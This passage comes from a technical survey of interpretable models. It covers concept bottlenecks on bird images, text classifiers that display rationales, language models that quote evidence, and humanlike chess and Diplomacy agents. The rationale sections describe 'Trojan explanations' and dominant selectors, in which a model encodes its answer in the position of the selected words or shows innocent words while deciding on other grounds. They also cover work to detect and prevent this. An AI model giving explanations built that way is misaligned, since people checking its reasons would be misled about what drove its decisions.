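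Leakage is probably a source of much of the accuracy reported for concept models on CUB. Saralajew and colleagues point out that such models often exceed 70% accuracy, about twice what the recorded attributes support. The usual training labels encourage leakage. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so a bird whose legs are hidden still has a label for leg colour. These labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only 82% of the time. A model that predicts them with 95% accuracy must be recognising the species first and then filling in its typical attributes.

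Saralajew and colleagues then restricted what each concept score could depend on. With an ordinary network whose field of view covered the whole bird, a linear classifier identified the species from the concept scores 72% of the time. This fell to 43% when each score could use only a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, and to 16% with patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Most of the information had therefore come from outside the small area around the named feature, although swapping the network may have changed more than its field of view. Joint training with the 33-pixel patches raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% at the expense of concept accuracy, which fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

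Linear models have a more serious fault, which is that they can classify accurately even when their concepts are nonsense. Suppose an encoder describes a picture with two numbers, a and b, and the "concepts" are p = a + b and q = a − b. Whatever p and q are named, the next layer can recover a = (p + q)/2 and b = (p − q)/2, so the bottleneck loses no information. The same holds for thousands of numbers, as long as there are enough concepts and both steps are linear. Tapli and colleagues replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters, and then with words from an article on Roman law. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 stayed above 85% both times.

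A prototype network's measure of similarity may not match a person's judgment. *This looks like what?* reproduces a case in which a model gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of image parts that people may not find alike at all. Pardyl and colleagues measured the mismatch by showing 120 participants a prototype and asking them to pick the matching region of a new picture from four options. Participants chose correctly 60% of the time for PIP-Net and 69% for DisParQ, the best method. Guessing would give 25%, so people partly understand what these prototypes represent.

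### Repairs and what they cost

Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step before the concepts, so that the next layer can't simply undo them. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 88.0% to 82.3%. Also training the model to imitate a linear probe raised accuracy to 85.6%, compared with 91.3% for the probe itself. Using nonsense concepts now lowers accuracy by roughly 25 points, so the choice of concepts has begun to matter. But the model with nonsense concepts still reaches around 60% on a task where guessing gets 1%, so a lot of information still leaks through.

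Limiting the number of concepts is another way to block the same trick, because five scores can't carry all the information an encoder extracts from a picture, though each score can still carry some hidden information in its decimals. Shi and colleagues found that this limit lowered accuracy by half a point on easy datasets and by nearly ten points on birds.

Saralajew and colleagues tested the effect of rounding every concept score to yes or no, which removes the decimals. In an ordinary bottleneck trained with per-photograph labels, rounding cut the accuracy recoverable from the scores from 57.2% to 52.1%. With majority-vote labels it made almost no difference, because each species then has its own typical list of concepts, and that list is enough to identify it.

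Restricting scores to small patches is the most thorough repair, but it lowers accuracy by 29 points, by far the largest drop, and doesn't guarantee that a score refers to the right part of the bird. With majority-vote labels, the model often based its wing and tail scores on the head. Per-photograph labels made this much less common, but the accuracy of species predictions from the scores then fell to 25%.

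*Side channels* are unnamed values that the developer adds next to the concepts to carry whatever the concepts miss. They recover accuracy, but part of each prediction then depends on values that a person can't read or correct. Concept embedding models, a popular variant, have a similar effect because they attach a hidden list of numbers to each concept and predict from those lists. Saralajew and colleagues found that such a model classified 67.5% of bird images correctly, while a classifier given only the model's displayed concept scores classified 52.2% correctly. When they blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases.

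Some leakage may be worth keeping. Saralajew and colleagues share the view that a model with an incomplete concept list may need extra information to be accurate, provided its users know where that information enters. Testing can reveal this, and it takes effort but doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. A developer can replace the concepts with nonsense ones, try to reproduce the model's answers from the displayed scores alone, or hide a feature and check whether its score drops.

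Another test is to correct the concepts and see whether accuracy improves. Shi and colleagues raised the scores of concepts that were present in each picture, and accuracy on birds rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. When they scrambled which concept was which, accuracy fell to 53.5%, so the concept names do mean something in their model. The size of the gain is less certain because the concept labels used in training came from an object detector that looked only for concepts belonging to the correct species. If the corrections came from the same procedure, they revealed information about the correct species.

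### How far the 2021 claim holds

Rudin and colleagues wrote that researchers had designed many vision techniques "that do not sacrifice accuracy but gain substantial interpretability". The papers they cited supported this for knee X-rays but not quite for birds, where ProtoPNet and the joint bottleneck both lost a few points of accuracy. The accuracy claim looks stronger now, because DisParQ stays within 0.2 points of its encoder on ImageNet and Places365, which are both far larger and more varied than the bird dataset, CUB.

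The claim that these models gain much interpretability is harder to defend. DisParQ shows which parts of a picture a prediction depends on, which could be enough to notice that a classifier relies on the background, but it doesn't provide a list of named facts to check. Saralajew and colleagues came closer to requiring such a list on CUB, and their models reached 43% accuracy or less. A hospital that wants radiologists to correct a model's findings needs that list. It should expect to lose little accuracy only where, as with knee arthritis, doctors already reach the diagnosis through the same few findings and someone has labelled them on each X-ray.

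## Text classifiers that must show the words they used

Text already consists of parts that people can read, so nobody has to list and label concepts first, as they must for an image classifier that reasons through named concepts. A developer can simply require a text classifier to base its decision on a few words of the input and to display them. Researchers call the displayed words a *rationale*. A rationale lets a moderator see which phrase got a comment removed, or a doctor see which sentence of a trial report led to the verdict on a drug. The capability cost is the accuracy the classifier loses by ignoring the rest of the text.

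### A selector and a predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split the classifier into two neural networks. The *selector* reads the whole text and marks each word 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). The *predictor* receives only the kept words and predicts the label. Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. Training adjusts both networks together to minimise

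(prediction − label)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|,

where zₜ is the mark on word t. The second term charges λ₁ for every word kept. The third charges λ₂ for every switch between keeping and dropping, so it favours phrases over scattered words.

In an invented example, the hotel review "The spotless room and wonderful staff made our weekend" is labeled 1, for positive. λ₁ is 0.01 and λ₂ is 0.02.

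| Words kept | Prediction | Squared error | Length penalty | Switch penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spotless | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.060 |
| wonderful staff | 0.92 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.066 |
| spotless, wonderful | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.101 |
| all nine words | 0.98 | 0.000 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.090 |

Keeping "spotless" alone has the lowest total, and the classifier still gets the review right. Either adjective would have been enough.

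Finding good selections is much harder in real training. A review of 145 words, the average length in Lei and colleagues' main dataset, allows 2¹⁴⁵ selections, which is more than 10⁴³. Neural networks normally learn by following the slope of the error, but a mark that jumps from 0 to 1 has no slope. Lei and colleagues therefore have the selector output probabilities, draw a few selections at random, and estimate the slope as the average of

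cost(z) × ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ,

where p(z | x) is the probability of selection z for text x, and θ stands for the selector's adjustable numbers. Training then makes cheap selections more likely. The estimate is noisy because it rests on so few samples. The two networks can also lock each other into a bad solution, if the predictor adapts to poor early selections and the selector then learns to supply more of the same.

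The method worked well on beer reviews, where the task was to predict separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. When the selector kept 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, 96% of those words came from sentences about appearance. With only a few words kept, the predicted ratings were nearly as accurate as those of a model that used the whole review. On a help forum for Ubuntu software, selection improved the search for similar questions. The ranking score rose from 53.0 with the full body of each question to 55.6 with a third of the words, probably because the bodies contain many irrelevant details.

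### FRESH separates the two steps

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid joint training. Their method, FRESH, has three steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use it to score the importance of each word.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. Train a new classifier on the kept words alone.

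The explanation is *faithful by construction*, meaning that it contains every word the prediction could have used. This holds even if the importance scores are poor, because the final classifier receives only those words.

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH and Lei and colleagues' method with a classifier that reads the full text. They built all three on BERT, a pretrained language network from 2018. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms in each class and are averaged over the classes (100 is perfect). It shows the best variant of each selective method on each dataset, which slightly inflates their scores.

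| Task | Average length in words | Share kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 17 | 20% (about 3 words) | 90 | 74 | 81 |
| News topics | 30 | 20% (about 6) | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Results of medical trials | 349 | 10% (about 35) | 73 | 53 | 68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 728 | 30% (about 218) | 95 | 87 | 94 |
| Questions about a passage | 297 | 20% (about 59) | 68 | 64 | 67 |

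FRESH loses between 1 and 9 points. Joint training loses more, and much of that loss comes from its instability. On single sentences, Lei and colleagues' method scored from 47 to 84 depending on the random starting point, and its best run beat every run of FRESH.

### ERASER and its measures

To make such comparisons easier, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. The average text length in each dataset ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens (words or pieces of words). The benchmark measures accuracy and how closely the evidence a model selects matches the human marks. One matching score compares individual words. Another counts a selected passage as a match if the words it shares with a human-marked passage make up more than half of all the words in the two passages combined.

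Two further measures concern faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its chosen answer on text x, and let r be the rationale:

- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose a model is 95% sure of its answer on the full text, 40% sure without the rationale and 90% sure with the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when the rationale is removed, here 0.55, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, here 0.05, and lower is better. DeYoung and colleagues use these two measures for models that read the whole text and then rank the words. Such models were not trained on texts with words removed, so their confidence may drop for that reason alone. The scores are also of little use for judging whether a rationale will help in training, since *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025)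 found that good sufficiency did not predict which rationales would improve classification.

A classifier can also be accurate when the passages it shows differ from the ones people would choose. On the film reviews in the ERASER benchmark, Lei and colleagues' method selected passages that almost never matched the ones people had marked, yet it reached an F1 of 92, compared with 97 for a model that used the full text.

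ERASER's results on its longest documents show how a weak baseline can hide a loss in performance. On full articles about medical trials, a method that first picked sentences scored 71, and the full-text model scored 43. But the articles were too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues gave the full-text model older, weaker word representations. The sentence picker used BERT and had also learned from human-marked evidence.

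### Where the gap is small and where it is large

Classifiers lose little accuracy on film reviews because the reviews repeat their verdict. When Jain and colleagues showed readers only a random unbroken 30% of each review, they judged its sentiment correctly 84% of the time. Readers reached 92% with the passages FRESH chose and 99% with passages marked by humans. A single 17-word sentence has no such repetition. Keeping only three of its words may drop a "not" or a "but", and the F1 score falls by 9 points, although the task is also to judge sentiment. The number of words kept therefore matters as well as the percentage.

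*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of words the classifier used from beer reviews. Its best method classified opinions of a beer's appearance with 84.6% accuracy from 10% of the words, 88.7% from 20% and 89.7% from 30%. For aroma, the figures were 86.9%, 89.7% and 83.2%. Extra words can't remove information, so the drop in aroma accuracy at 30% must come from training. Each figure is from a single run.

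The gap can be large when the answer depends on several distant passages. Suppose a classifier must decide whether a drug worked better than a placebo from this trial report: "Pain scores in the drug group fell from 60 to 41. Nurses recorded few side effects. Scores in the placebo group fell from 61 to 42." The right answer is no, because both groups improved by 19 points. In another report with the same first sentence, the placebo group might have gone from 61 to 60, and the right answer would be yes. If the classifier may keep only one sentence and the selector keeps the first, the predictor receives identical words in both cases and must get one of them wrong, like the bird classifier that could not tell crows from ravens.

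*Why do you think that?* (2020) tested classifiers that could use only one sentence of a text. They reached an F1 of 90 when checking factual claims against a source text, but only 53 on film reviews, where scores varied widely between runs. A review may convey its verdict repeatedly without stating it in any one sentence, though unstable training probably also contributed to the low score.

The same contrast appears in much longer texts. *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) classifies celebrities from collections of tweets that average 77,000 tokens, using only a few short excerpts. It scored 78 for gender, for which a single phrase such as "my husband" can be strong evidence, and 55 for occupation. An earlier system based on word statistics scored 73 and 52. The earlier system did better on fame and birth year, which few single excerpts reveal, scoring 55 and 62 compared with 43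 and 57 for MIL-BERT. On European Union laws with over 4,000 possible topics, MIL-BERT scored 69 and an ordinary BERT classifier scored 73.

### The selector can decide the answer itself

In the trial example, the selector can get around the one-sentence limit because it reads the whole report and can work out the answer first. It could then keep the first sentence whenever the drug is better and the last sentence whenever it is not. The predictor would learn this code and answer correctly. It would receive only the displayed sentence, but what the sentence says would not be the reason for the decision. The concept scores of image classifiers can contain hidden information in a similar way.

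*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes two forms of the problem. In a *Trojan explanation*, the selection carries a code that people would not notice, such as its position or punctuation. With a *dominant selector*, the selected words look reasonable but did not determine the classification. The paper gives the example of a film review that says "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A selector might classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed", so a reader would see an innocent misunderstanding instead of a prejudice.

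To look for codes, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict each model's decision from only the positions of the kept words. For Lei and colleagues' method, this worked 69% of the time on film reviews, where guessing would give 50%, and 41% of the time on news topics, where guessing would give 25%. For FRESH, the figures were 54% and 35%. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a signal in the positions does not prove that the predictor uses it.

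Liu and colleagues showed that a predictor can easily learn meaningless patterns. They trained one on an essentially random 10% of each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, but this accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% with the same words, so those words contained little real information about the opinion. In one example where the selector and predictor were trained together, the selector kept only a full stop from a positive review, and the predictor had learned to treat the full stop as praise.

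So knowing that the classifier used only the selected words doesn't explain why the selector chose them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH has this limit. Training the final classifier separately prevents the two networks from learning a shared code, but the importance scores still come from a black-box model that has processed the whole text and predicted an answer.

### Repairs

One fix adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the dropped words, and penalises the selector when that network succeeds. This trains the selector to include all the relevant evidence in the rationale, but it can reduce accuracy. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) found that such a system scored 70 on sorting scientific abstracts by hypothesis, while the two-network version scored 75 and a standard classifier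 scored 78.

Another approach stops the predictor from learning a code. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) train the predictor to estimate the label from any subset of the input, so that it isn't tuned to one selector. They use this kind of predictor to build explanations and to detect codes in existing ones.

Liu and colleagues attack the predictor during training. A second selector searches positive reviews for words that make the predictor answer "negative", and vice versa. If a full stop is enough to change the answer, the predictor has learned a code. Training then pushes the predictor's answer on the selected words towards 50–50. After this training, with 20% of the words kept, the attacks succeeded about half the time, no better than guessing. On beer appearance with 10% of the words kept, the method improved the rationales and raised accuracy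 from 79.7% to 82.8%.

Cadigan and colleagues' design removes most of the opportunity for a code. In its main version, the network scores each excerpt separately for each class, and the highest-scoring excerpt supplies the class's score. The rest of the text can't influence that score. A reader knows why the excerpt was chosen, though not how the network scored it. Relying on a single excerpt also makes the design weak when evidence is spread across many.

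Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor first classifies the full text, the selector then picks supporting words, and a check confirms that those words alone lead to the same answer. Brinner and Zarrieß build a related system in which one network both classifies the full text and marks the important words.

| System | F1 on film reviews | F1 on scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|
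| Standard classifier | 96.5 | 77.6 |
| Selector and predictor | 93.0 | 75.3 |
| Three networks | 95.5 | 70.3 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß | 97.5 | 77.7 |

They attribute the small lead over the standard classifier to chance. The accuracy loss disappears because the classifier no longer has to ignore any words, but this also removes the guarantee. The marked words support the decision, but unmarked words may have influenced it too. In the "Iran" example, such a system could still display only "disappointed".

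### Language models that must quote their evidence

Developers can now tell a language model to quote the passages behind its answer. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, tested this with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since superseded, on 300 texts from each of five datasets. On the three datasets with shorter texts, requiring the models to quote before answering changed their accuracy by −3.4 to +2.1 points, differences that could be due to chance.

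On long articles about medical trials, GPT-4's accuracy appeared to rise from 81% to 89%, but the second figure leaves out articles for which it returned no valid quotation. It returned one for 179 of the 300 articles and answered 159 of those correctly, so its success rate over all 300 was 53% if a missing quotation counts as a failure. Gemini's gain on health questions, from 79% to 82%, is more trustworthy because it almost always returned a valid quotation.

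These models read the whole document, so their quotations lack the guarantee that a selector-predictor model provides. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) tested language models on questions about people's public footprints. Between 1% and 30% of their cited answers included a quotation that was not in the record word for word. Exact quotations also accompanied wrong answers. On a set of yes-or-no questions where "no" was correct, Mistral Medium gave exact quotations with 40 wrong answers and 32 right ones. An analyser built to answer only from certified evidence was right 87% of the time, compared with 49% to 73% for the language models' quote-backed answers. It gave only 61 such answers, while the language models gave between 97 and 397, so one drawback was the number of questions it left unanswered.

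Elbakian and Carton also gave the models only the evidence that people had marked, which comes closer to measuring how much accuracy a stronger model loses. On questions about a passage, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 89% to 83% and Gemini's from 89% to 80%. FRESH had lost only 1 point on the same kind of question, but its full-text baseline was so weak that it had little accuracy to lose. More capable models can use context that weaker ones can't, so the gap may widen as models improve.

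On the other four datasets, both models did better when given only the evidence people had marked. For example, GPT-4 rose from 78% to 92% on detecting personal attacks. This suggests that finding the right words is often harder than classifying the text from them, but the human selection may have given away some answers. People had marked evidence only in comments that contained an attack, so an empty selection could signal "no attack".

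The performance gap between unrestricted models and those that must ignore everything they do not show has not clearly narrowed. It was 1 point for FRESH on film reviews in 2020, and 1 to 3.5 points for the two- and three-network systems that Brinner and Zarrieß tested in 2025. Models that quote their evidence avoid most of this loss because they can still use the rest of the text. A developer who needs the restriction can pass only the quotations to a second model and use that model's answer, but someone then has to check whether the first model's choice of quotations encodes the answer.

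## Game-playing agents held to humanlike or readable play

A reader can compare a text classifier's single answer with the words on display. Chess programs are harder to follow because they make dozens of choices in a row, and the point of a move may only become clear ten moves later. Displaying a program's inputs doesn't explain its moves, because everyone can already see the board. Researchers have therefore constrained the play itself. They have trained programs to choose moves that people would choose, built agents that leave a weaker partner in manageable positions, and written decision rules that people can read.

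### Predicting human moves

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human chess moves. Each network learned from 12 million games on Lichess, a free online chess site, between players in one narrow rating band. The lowest band starts at 1100 and the highest at 1900. Each network takes a position and outputs the move that players in its band are most likely to make, without looking ahead.

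The five Maia networks listed in the paper had peak accuracies of 50.8% to 52.9% in predicting human moves. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero, matched at most 46%. Chess sites usually make an engine beatable by limiting how far it searches, but this does not make its play humanlike. The strongest versions of Stockfish predicted moves better than the weakened ones for players of almost every level, including players they would easily beat.

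No program could predict human moves with 100% accuracy, because players choose different moves in the same position. If 60% of players choose one move and 40% choose another, the best possible prediction is right 60% of the time. Maia's 53% accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the other 47% of its moves look inhuman.

Three later systems raised the score. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which treats a game as a text whose words are moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which treats each of the 64 squares as a unit. The table compares them on the same 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games.

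| System | Human moves predicted | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% | 92 million |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |

Maia-2 looks weaker here than it did on its own test set, where it averaged 53.25% against 51.39% for the best single Maia network. It was trained on slower games and takes only the current position as input. Monroe and colleagues found that including the previous seven positions helps a lot in predicting the next move.

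Maia-3's test positions leave out moves by players with less than 30 seconds left, when people play worst. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) kept those moves and gave its network the clock times as an input. Its model scored 57.88% on Maia-3's kind of test, compared with 57.46% for Maia-3, and 56.79% on all positions, compared with 55.45%. In a set of positions where players were nearly out of time, people blundered on 11.6% of moves. A smaller version of the model blundered on 11.4%. An otherwise similar network without the clock blundered on only 9.5%, which made it less humanlike because it played too well.

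### Why Maia's weakness is not a capability cost

In Zhang and colleagues' online trial, the original Maia performed at a level of about 2140 against opponents rated 2500. Leela and Stockfish are far stronger than any human. The gap between Maia and an engine doesn't measure how much strength a program loses by playing like a human, because Maia and Leela differ in several ways at once. Leela is trained to win, whereas Maia is trained to match people's moves, including their mistakes. Leela also examines many lines of play before it moves, which Maia doesn't do. Nobody tried to make Maia strong, so its losses don't show how strong a humanlike player could be.

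Imitating players doesn't reproduce their strength. The weakest Maia networks appear to play better than the players they imitate, because bad habits may differ from player to player, and the most popular move avoids most of them. The strongest networks play worse than the players they imitate, probably because strong players calculate ahead and a network that only copies their moves does not.

Monroe and colleagues also trained a network with the Maia-3 design on games that Leela had played against itself. It made Leela over 100 Elo points stronger, and Leela with such networks beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. They conclude that human compatibility and performance "need not be opposing goals". The result supports this for the network's design, but the humanlike network and the strong one have different parameters, learned from different games, and neither is both humanlike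 and strong. Measuring how much strength an agent loses by playing like a human requires a single agent that pursues both goals, with an adjustable balance between them.

### Search anchored to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, built agents with such a dial. Their method for games in which players move at the same time is called piKL. It starts from a *policy*, a rule that gives each available move a probability. Let τ(a) be the probability that a person would play move a, as estimated by a network trained on human games. Let Q(a) be the expected result of the move and π(a) the probability that the agent plays it. The agent chooses π to maximise

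Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The first sum is the agent's expected result. The second, known as the *KL divergence*, is zero when the agent plays exactly as people do and grows as its play departs from theirs. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for departing.

The solution takes three steps.

1. At the best π, moving a little probability from one move to another can't improve the total. An extra sliver of probability must therefore be worth the same on every move.
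2. On move a, that worth is the derivative of the total, Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ. Set it equal to a constant c.
3. Rearranging gives log(π(a)/τ(a)) = Q(a)/λ − (c + λ)/λ. The last term is the same for every move, so it only scales the probabilities until they add up to 1.

The result is

π(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) over all moves. Each move's probability is its human probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its value.

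Suppose there are three moves, each valued by its expected score, where a win is 1 and a loss is 0 (all figures are invented).

| Move | Human probability | Value | Agent with λ = 0.5 | Agent with λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the natural move | 60% | 0.50 | 55.5% | 8.7% |
| B | 30% | 0.55 | 30.7% | 11.9% |
| C, strong but hard to see | 10% | 0.70 | 13.8% | 79.4% |
| Expected score | 0.535 | | 0.543 | 0.665 |

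The last column uses values measured relative to A, which doesn't change the probabilities once the weights are scaled to sum to 1. The weights are 0.6 × e⁰ = 0.6 for A, 0.3 × e¹ ≈ 0.82 for B and 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46 for C. Their sum is about 6.88, and 5.46/6.88 ≈ 79.4%. With λ = 0.5, the agent plays almost like a person and gains almost nothing, while with λ = 0.05 it usually finds the strong move. The rule strengthens human play only by choosing among moves that people sometimes make, so if no person would ever play C, the agent would never play it either, however good it was.

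In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used ordinary tree search, which tries out lines of play and spends more effort on promising ones. It approximately solves a similar problem, with the KL divergence measured in the other direction. The same reasoning then gives π(a) = λτ(a)/(c − Q(a)), where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Good moves again gain probability, though less steeply. Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form of the penalty critical.

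### What the anchor costs in chess, Go and Diplomacy

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reported that adding search made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting people's moves. Jacob and colleagues reversed that result by changing the settings to keep the search closer to Maia's own probabilities. They ran 50 trial lines per move.

| Players predicted | Imitating network alone | With search, best anchor | With search, weakest anchor tested |
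|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search improved prediction most for the strongest chess players, which fits the idea that they plan further ahead. It also made the agents much stronger. Most settings improved both prediction and strength, and some agents won more than 90% of their games against the network without search while still predicting people's moves better than it did.

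These experiments show that pure imitation makes an agent weaker without making it more humanlike. Jacob and colleagues played the anchored agents only against the imitating networks, so the results don't measure how much weaker a humanlike agent is than the best engine.

They did make that kind of comparison in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres. All players move at once, and they need to cooperate as well as conquer to succeed. In the version they used, players can't talk. Because a move's value depends on what the other six players do, piKL simulates many rounds in which every player adjusts to the others, and uses each move's average value over those rounds. Setting λ to zero removes the anchor but leaves the networks and the one-turn search unchanged, so the baseline is unusually fair.

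With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as the imitating network and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than the search without an anchor and predicted human moves about 6% better. So a light anchor made the agent stronger, though the agent with the heavier anchor (λ = 0.1) was weaker than the one with λ = 0.001.

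The anchored agent's advantage over unanchored search is small and may depend on the opponents. When Jacob and colleagues drew the seven players at random from a pool of eight agents, the anchored agent scored 32.9% on average and the best unanchored agent 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The imitating network averaged 7.9%.

Anchoring an agent to human play probably helps in Diplomacy because the other players behave like people, or like networks trained on people, and an agent that expects them to play optimally prepares for the wrong moves. DORA is the extreme case because it learned without any human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes it as superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but poor in the seven-player game with agents other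 than itself. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human moves. The benefit of anchoring should be much smaller in chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss and the best move is good against anyone.

### Humanlike play at expert level

Allie, a humanlike program, keeps up with strong people while searching only about 50 lines per move on average. Its network predicts a person's next move, how many seconds the person will think, and who will win. The program multiplies the predicted thinking time by a constant to decide how many lines to search. If the constant were 10, it would search 20 lines for a recapture that people play in two seconds and 120 for a difficult decision that takes them 12 seconds.

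Zhang and colleagues tested several versions in 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess.

| Version of Allie | Average gap from the opponent's rating | Performance against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 127 | 2136 |
| Same search for every move | 80 | 2318 |
| More search where people think longer | 49 | 2528 |

Search added nearly 400 Elo points to Allie's strength against the strongest opponents, enough to raise an expected score of about 11% to 50%. The moves stayed about as humanlike, with the share of human moves predicted going from 55.7% to 55.9%. Allie searched more in positions where people think longer, which took no more computing power on average than searching evenly. Players complained about blunders late in the game and long pauses over obvious moves. They also knew they were playing a program, so the trial doesn't show whether Allie could pass for a person.

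Allie aimed to match its opponent's level, so the trial did not test humanlike play above the level of the best people. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) gives some evidence about players near the top. Carlson's system takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 considers most likely, gets Stockfish's evaluation of each, and learns how to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. For fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1%. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, it improved the fit to human moves by less than 1%. The best players thus choose moves that an engine also rates highly, and an agent that imitates them should have to give up less strength than one that imitates club players.

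Between 76% and 98% of the positions Carlson first collected from Lichess players rated above 3000 came from engine accounts or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. A developer who trained on these positions without filtering them would get a model of engine play and mistake it for a model of grandmaster play. After filtering, 105 players remained in the evaluation.

### Agents built for a weaker partner

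Playing like a human is one way for an agent to be a good partner, but its partner mainly needs positions it can handle. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, count a strong agent's move as interpretable only if a weaker agent could take over afterwards and continue well. The strong agent doesn't have to explain the move. This definition suits a driver who may have to take over from a self-driving car at any moment and has no time to read an explanation.

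They tested it with two forms of team chess. In *tag team*, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the two can't consult. In *hand and brain*, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses the move. The weak partner was usually the Maia network trained on players rated 1100. The opposing team paired the same weak partner with a version of Leela that plays at roughly 3050 Elo.

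Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of strong partner.

- *Tree* searches ahead with Maia's own predictions and evaluations, and makes no use of a stronger engine.
- *Expector* has models of the other players. In tag team it works through the possible coin tosses for the next two moves and picks the move with the best average outcome, as judged by Leela.
- *Attuned* is Leela with further training on 10,000 games of team chess.

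The table gives each agent's share of the points against Leela, where 50% means an even match.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess, alone (tag-team version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia itself | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

The solo column suggests a very large loss of capability, while the team columns suggest a gain. Which result matters depends on whether the agent will have a partner. Maia's results in the last row show that being weak and humanlike was not enough to produce the gain in team play.

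In the tag-team games, Expector gained its lead through its partner's better moves. Expector itself lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning probability per move, compared with 1.16 for the opposing Leela, so accommodating its partner made its own moves worse by 0.21 points. But its partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner, and this 0.84-point advantage was four times as large as Expector's 0.21-point disadvantage.

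Part of that saving came from setting traps rather than helping a partner. Expector often steered the game so that the opposing weak player made mistakes. A version that only set traps scored 62.5%, while a version that only helped its own partner scored 57.0%. The second figure is the better guide to what a cooperative agent could gain in a task without an opponent.

All the weak partners were programs, and the agents' performance depended heavily on being designed for them. When Hamade and colleagues paired Expector with models of 23 individual Lichess players it had not been designed for, it still beat Leela, with a median score of 53.3%. But it lost, scoring 44.0%, when its partner was a weakened version of Stockfish that is about as strong as the weakest Maia but plays in a very different style. A developer would therefore have to test the agent with the people who will use it.

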